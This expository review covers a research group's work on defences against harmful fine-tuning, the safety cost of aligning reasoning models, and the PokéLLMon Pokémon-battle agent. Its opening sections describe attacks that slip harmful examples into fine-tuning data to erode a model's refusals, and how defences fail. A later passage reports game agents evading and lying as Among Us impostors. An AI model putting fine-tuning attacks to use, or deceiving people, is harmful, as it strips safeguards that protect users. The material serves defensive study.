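In fine-tuning on 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them harmful, Booster reduced Llama2-7B's harmful score from 33.7% to 8.3% and left accuracy at about 93%. The score fell from 64.3% to 11.2% on Google's Gemma2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Booster was much less effective when the customer's task was answering open-ended questions, reducing the score only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Lisa reached 14.3% on that task.

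The rehearsal worked with as few as 50 harmful examples, but with 20 the harmful score was 54.0%. The settings also have to be chosen carefully, because raising *α* from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score to 72.4%, more than twice the score with no defence.

### Where the defences hold and where they fail

The Booster paper tests all three defences under the same conditions, on Llama2-7B and film reviews:

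| Defence | Harmful score, 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | Harmful score, 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | Harmful score, 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | Task accuracy, 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | Alignment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 61.7% | 75.3% | 93.1% | 0.54 h |
| Vaccine | 28.3% | 55.2% | 73.8% | 93.7% | 1.06 h |
| Lisa | 23.7% | 39.1% | 51.5% | 92.3% | 0.54 h |
| Booster | 8.3% | 25.5% | 50.9% | 93.2% | 1.86 h |

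Every defence gets worse as the customer uploads more data or a larger share of harmful data. At 2,500 examples, Vaccine is almost useless, and a model protected by Lisa or Booster gives harmful answers to about half of the unsafe prompts.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. With the same model, task, number of examples and share of harmful data, the score without a defence is 55.2% in the Vaccine paper, 44.7% in the Lisa paper and 33.7% in the Booster paper. The papers use different alignment data and training settings, which evidently affect the score as much as some of the defences do.

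Outside researchers have raised similar doubts. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025), Zixuan Hu of Nanyang Technological University and colleagues argue that defences which rehearse an attack cannot anticipate unknown ones, and that their performance drops sharply when the share of harmful data rises or the attack changes. The researchers' method needs no rehearsal. During the customer's fine-tuning job, it gives less weight to examples that fit badly with the alignment data. They report harmful scores of around 1% against several kinds of attack, and their largest improvement, 74.4%, came when 90% of the data was harmful. They were promoting a competing method, so this is not a neutral test, but the Booster paper's own results also show performance falling as harmful data increases.

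The Vaccine paper partly answers this by arguing that a provider's ordinary screening would probably catch a dataset with a very high share of harmful examples. That argument doesn't cover the 2,500-example test, where only 10% of the examples were harmful.

A second criticism concerns RepNoise and TAR, two defences from other groups that, like Booster, use harmful examples during alignment. Qi and colleagues re-tested both and found that they can become much less effective than their developers claimed. The Booster paper accepts that such defences fail in some "corner" cases and may face attacks that are hard to predict, but argues that the research should continue. The survey calls Qi and colleagues' claims "very controversial", but accepts that early defences are sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the wording of the system prompt. Its sources for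 this include Antidote, a defence that Huang developed without Hu and that works by deleting harmful parameters.

All of the group's tests use attacks that mix undisguised harmful examples with ordinary ones. Newer attacks disguise the harmful data or use harmless-looking examples chosen to weaken a model's refusals. Huang and colleagues decline to rank the defences in their survey because each paper uses different attacks and data, and they call for a shared benchmark.

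The survey also recommends reinforcement learning over the supervised training used in all of the group's three papers, and ranks LoRA last, though it needs by far the fewest resources. It prefers GPT-4 for judging harmful answers because its ratings are closer to people's, but the group uses a free classifier. Open questions include whether every attack shifts the hidden representations, and why methods that raise the harmful loss sometimes damage a model so badly that it repeats a single word.

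The survey is "pessimistic" about defending models whose parameters anyone can download, because the user controls the entire training process. An appendix questions whether a developer is clearly responsible for a model that a user has fine-tuned and runs independently. It lists this view among the authors' "personal opinions" without saying who holds which, so it is not evidence of what Hu individually thinks about AI risk.

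### The cost of safety training for reasoning

The defences above are meant to preserve a model's safety alignment. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what alignment takes away from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built on the same Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples each, using two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, has the same short line of thought followed by a refusal. SafeChain, from another group, contains long reasoning.

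The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, followed by its harmful score.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6%, 60.4% | 35.4%, 0.8% | 51.5%, 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6%, 50.7% | 40.4%, 6.3% | 54.6%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5%, 29.5% | 34.9%, 1.2% | 41.4%, 30.5% |

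The original Qwen model had scored 40.4% on GPQA with a harmful score of 16.7%, so learning to reason had made all three models less safe. DirectRefusal reversed the loss of safety but erased the whole gain in reasoning. Part of the loss in reasoning may come from the dataset's format, which teaches a model to stop thinking almost at once. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less, and LIMO-32B lost eight points of accuracy without becoming any safer. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could even improve reasoning on some tests.

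Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because it covers only one base model, two small datasets and supervised training. The DeepSeek model lost just one point with SafeChain. The team suggests the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's text, so the examples resembled what the model being trained would have written anyway.

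The general idea was not new. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of an "alignment tax", in which training on human feedback made models worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. Researchers have since taken up the narrower problem and the name "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce the loss, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with the DirectRefusal results.

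*SAVeR²* (November 2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so there is no tax if the model performs at least as well as before. Its method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and trains the model on them with rewards that a program can check.

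## Language models that play games, 2024 to 2026

In *POKÉLLMON* (2024), Hu, Huang and Liu introduced PokéLLMon, an LLM agent that plays Pokémon battles against people online. They called it the first LLM agent to reach human parity in a tactical battle game.

### Why Pokémon battles

Each player has six Pokémon, with one on the field at a time. Every turn, both players secretly choose either one of the active Pokémon's four moves or a switch to another Pokémon. A Pokémon that runs out of hit points faints, and a player whose whole team has fainted loses. Damage depends heavily on types. A fire attack does double damage to a grass Pokémon, for instance, and some attacks do nothing to certain types. PokéLLMon plays "random battles", in which the server draws both teams from a pool of more than 1,000 species.

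Hu and colleagues chose Pokémon battles because a program can describe the state of a battle in text without losing information, and the model can take its turn without the time pressure of a game like StarCraft II. Win rates are easy to measure, and players can find human opponents at any hour on the website Pokémon Showdown.

To save time, the team first tested models against a scripted bot that follows fixed rules about types and the power of moves. Human players won 59.84% of 254 battles against it. GPT-4, given only a description of the battle, won 26% of 100. Llama 2 won 8% and GPT-3.5 won 4%, both less than the 10.4% won by a program that always picks the most powerful move.

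The models often got type matchups wrong. The team tested them on all 324 pairings of attack type and defending type, and GPT-4 answered 262 correctly (81%, although the paper's text gives 84.0%). A single turn in a real battle can involve many such comparisons, so the models have many chances to make a mistake.

### Feedback, facts and votes

PokéLLMon adds three things to GPT-4 without any training. The first is feedback on earlier turns. In one battle without this feedback, the agent used Crabhammer, a water move, against a Toxicroak, whose Dry Skin ability can cancel damage from water. A person would have seen the word "Immune" on the screen, but the agent's text description left it out, so the agent tried the same attack again. The opponent used the free turns to triple Toxicroak's attack strength, and won.

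The improved prompt lists the hit points each side lost, how effective the last attack was, who moved first and any side effects. Hu and colleagues call this "in-context reinforcement learning" because the text replaces a numerical reward. But the model's parameters do not change, and the agent learns only within the battle. With feedback, it won 36% of its battles against the bot.

The agent gets feedback only after a mistake, and one bad switch can lose it a Pokémon. It therefore also receives facts from a Pokédex, the encyclopaedia of the Pokémon games. Adding type relationships raised the win rate from 36% to 55%, adding descriptions of moves and abilities raised it to only 40%, and adding both raised it to 58%. The descriptions also allowed some cleverer play. In one battle, the agent's Klefki faced a Rhydon with a dangerous ground attack. The agent would normally have switched, but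 it used Magnet Rise, a move that lifts Klefki off the ground for five turns.

PokéLLMon prompts the model for an action three times and takes the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Hu and colleagues compared this with two other popular methods. Chain-of-thought prompting makes the model write out its reasoning before it acts, and tree-of-thought prompting makes it propose three actions and choose the best.

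| Method, with feedback and facts | Win rate against the bot | Switch rate | Switches made straight after another switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 58% | 17.05% | 6.21% |
| Chain of thought | 54% | 26.15% | 10.77% |
| Tree of thought | 60% | 19.70% | 5.88% |
| Self-consistency | 64% | 16.00% | 1.99% |

The last column measures what the team calls panic switching. When facing a powerful opponent, the agent sometimes switches Pokémon several turns in a row. Each switch uses up a turn, so the opponent can attack or strengthen itself without being attacked. In one battle, three consecutive switches let the opponent quadruple its attack strength and then defeat all of the agent's Pokémon. Chain-of-thought prompting made this worse, because the agent would write about how dangerous the opposing Pokémon was and then switch again.

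Hu and colleagues compare this to a person overthinking under stress. In later work, they give a plainer explanation, that each stretch of generated reasoning adds some randomness, so the agent can reach a different conclusion every turn. Voting averages out some of this randomness.

With 100 battles per method, luck could easily explain the gaps between 58% and 64% and between 58% and 54%, but not the jump from 26% to 58%. The switching figures are also fairly reliable, since 100 battles contain hundreds of switches.

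### How good is human parity?

PokéLLMon played people on Pokémon Showdown on 25 and 26 January 2024. It won 48.57% of 105 battles on the ranked ladder, where the site pairs players with similar ratings. It also won 56% of 50 battles against an invited player with more than 15 years' experience of the games, whom the team took to represent average human ability. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 39% to 58% for the ladder and 42% to 70% for the invited player.

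PokéLLMon struggled most against patient opponents. In 16 of the ladder battles, the human raised a Pokémon's defences and kept healing it. The move Recover restores half of a Pokémon's hit points, so attacks that do less damage than that cannot wear it down. A player can counter this by spending several turns building up attack strength first, but PokéLLMon tends to choose moves that help immediately. It won three of those 16 battles, compared with 48 of the other 89.

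Experienced players could also trick the agent. In one battle it had a single chance to use a strengthened dragon attack. The opponent sent in Kyurem, which is weak to dragon attacks. The agent considered only the Pokémon currently facing it and used the attack, but the opponent swapped Kyurem for Tapu Bulu, which is immune, just as the attack came.

A more basic problem with the ladder result is that matchmaking pushes nearly everyone's win rate towards 50% by pairing players of similar strength, as Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*. Only someone well below human level would lose much more than half the time. A rate of 48.57% therefore suggests that PokéLLMon was not well below human level, but gives little idea of where on the ladder it belonged.

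Pokémon Showdown corrects for this with a statistic called GXE, which estimates a player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The site also calculates a Glicko-1 rating from a player's full history. Hu and colleagues reported neither. An earlier system, which Huang and Lee trained through self-play, had a GXE of 72% in random battles in 2019. The invited matches avoid the matchmaking problem, but they depend on the team's judgement that one person was an average player.

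Grigsby and colleagues trained their own agents on records of 475,000 human battles, and later also on battles between the agents. The best agent had an estimated 64% to 80% chance of beating a random opponent, depending on the version of the game, which put it in the top 10% of active usernames. They also ran PokéLLMon with GPT-4o in the four oldest versions and found it uncompetitive.

That is a harsh test for PokéLLMon, which was built for random battles. In the older formats, players design their own teams and battles can last more than 100 turns, while PokéLLMon's ladder battles averaged about 19. But the original claim for it was parity with humans in random battles, which is a fairly low bar. Random battles attract more casual players, and Grigsby and colleagues found that a simple rule-based bot did far better against humans there than in the older formats.

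### Adding search

A rival language-model agent soon overtook PokéLLMon. Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, combined a language model with minimax search, the method behind many chess programs, which assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. Looking one turn ahead, it picks the action *a* that makes this quantity largest:

min over *b* of E[ *v*(*x*′) ]

Here *b* is the opponent's action, *x*′ is the situation after both have acted, *v* is an estimate of how good that situation is, and E averages over chance events such as a missed attack. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns, and a player has only 150 seconds for the whole match. The language model keeps the search small by proposing a few sensible actions and the opponent's likeliest replies, and it estimates *v* where the search stops. Ordinary code calculates the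 damage, using statistics from past games to fill in what the opponent has not revealed.

The agent now considers what the opponent might do next, which addresses the weakness that the Kyurem trick exploited. With GPT-4o, PokéChamp won 76% of its battles against PokéLLMon and 84% against the strongest rule-based bot. With a small, eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it still won 64% of its battles against PokéLLMon using GPT-4o. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from the search.

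Karten and colleagues, who published the work at the ICML conference in 2025, also project a ladder rating that would place PokéChamp in the top 10% to 30% of players. The head-to-head results are better evidence, because the projection uses Elo, the site's standard rating, which Grigsby and colleagues consider noisy.

### From agent to benchmark

The journal version of PokéLLMon came out on 14 January 2026, according to Georgia Tech. The subtitle changed from *A Human-Parity Agent for Pokémon Battles with Large Language Models* to *A Grounding and Reasoning Benchmark for Large Language Models in Pokémon Battles*. "Grounding" here means tying a model's output to the state and rules of the game.

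The new version also has another remedy for panic switching, Last-Thoughts, which copies the agent's reasoning from the previous turn into the next prompt so that an agent that has just decided to stay and fight can see why. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) credit Last-Thoughts with making the agent substantially more consistent. They also cite the journal version as evidence that human players can still bait the agent into wasting attacks. Their account includes no GXE or Glicko-1 rating, so it is unclear whether the new version resolves the criticism of the ladder result.

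The Pokémon results above come from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the win rates are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how well a current model would play. Search has also helped in chess, where Schultz and colleagues combined it with language models in 2025 and reached grandmaster level.

### The survey of game agents

Hu is also first author of the survey, which the group posted in 2024 and revised in June 2026. The revision covers work published from January 2022 to 1 June 2026. Six of the nine authors screened titles and abstracts without seeing one another's votes, and a paper needed at least two votes to be read in full.

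The survey divides an agent into memory, reasoning, and perception and action. Working memory holds what the agent currently needs. Designers can enlarge the amount of text a model reads at once, summarise older events or carry key information forward, as Last-Thoughts does. Long-term memory lasts from one episode to the next, so the agent must decide what to keep. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves code that worked and reuses it as skills. In Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters, each character scores new events for importance and writes a summary for its long-term memory once the total passes a threshold.

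An agent's reasoning can improve through better prompts or further training. The prompting methods include chains of thought, votes among several chains, reflection on past failures, and GPTLens, a system that criticises its own answers. Training can use imitation of expert games, rewards for winning, or comparisons between better and worse play. A model's reasoning is usually much longer than the action that follows, so training can give the reasoning too much weight. Zhai and colleagues got better results by reducing that weight.

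A game-playing agent may receive text, data from the game's software or images, and it may respond with a named choice, keystrokes or code. PokéLLMon has one of the easier arrangements because it receives data already turned into text and picks from a short list of options.

Agents in a group must also decide what to tell one another. An agent can report what it has seen, what it infers or what it plans to do, and announcing plans helps keep two agents from doing the same job. In games with hidden roles, agents also have reasons to mislead. A study of *Among Us* found that agents playing the impostor relied more on evasive answers than on outright lies.

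Agents that work together also need a way to divide tasks. A central planner keeps the group consistent but becomes a bottleneck, while independent agents cope better with failures but may duplicate work. In Project Sid, thousands of Minecraft agents settled into jobs such as farming and mining without central control. Hu and colleagues are cautious about such results because researchers often give the agents shared goals or role templates at the start, which can produce much of the apparent self-organisation.

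The survey then matches six genres with the challenge that most shapes the design of an agent:

| Genre | Main challenge | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Responding fast enough | *Street Fighter III* | A well-reasoned move comes too late |
| Adventure | Keeping track of a changing world | *Zork* | The agent forgets its progress and repeats itself |
| Role-playing | Staying in character | *Avalon* | The agent gives away its secret identity |
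| Strategy | Planning around an opponent | Pokémon battles, poker | The agent falls for a bluff |
| Simulation | Behaving as the simulated system would | Generative Agents | Characters drift into unrealistic behaviour |
| Sandbox | Choosing and pursuing its own goals | *Minecraft* | The agent wanders aimlessly |

Pairing each genre with one challenge is a simplification. The survey's list of test environments puts *Diplomacy* under both role-playing and strategy, and *StarCraft II* under both action and strategy.

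One open problem Hu and colleagues identify is memory. They want it to work more like a model of the game world, which could predict what will happen next and discard details that no longer matter. On reasoning, they argue that a reward for winning does not show which step in a chain of thought went wrong, and that scoring every step usually requires expensive human labelling. They suggest learning from feedback in words, an idea close to PokéLLMon's. For fast games, they propose that a language model set the strategy and a smaller, faster controller carry it out.

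The survey also criticizes how researchers test game agents. Older benchmarks such as ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, generate many near-identical problems from templates. Win rates, which were part of the case for using Pokémon in 2024, do not show where or why an agent fails. The survey recommends more specific measures, such as PokéLLMon's rate of consecutive switches. That rate exposed a particular fault and, unlike the ladder win rate, does not depend on which other players the opponents were rated against.
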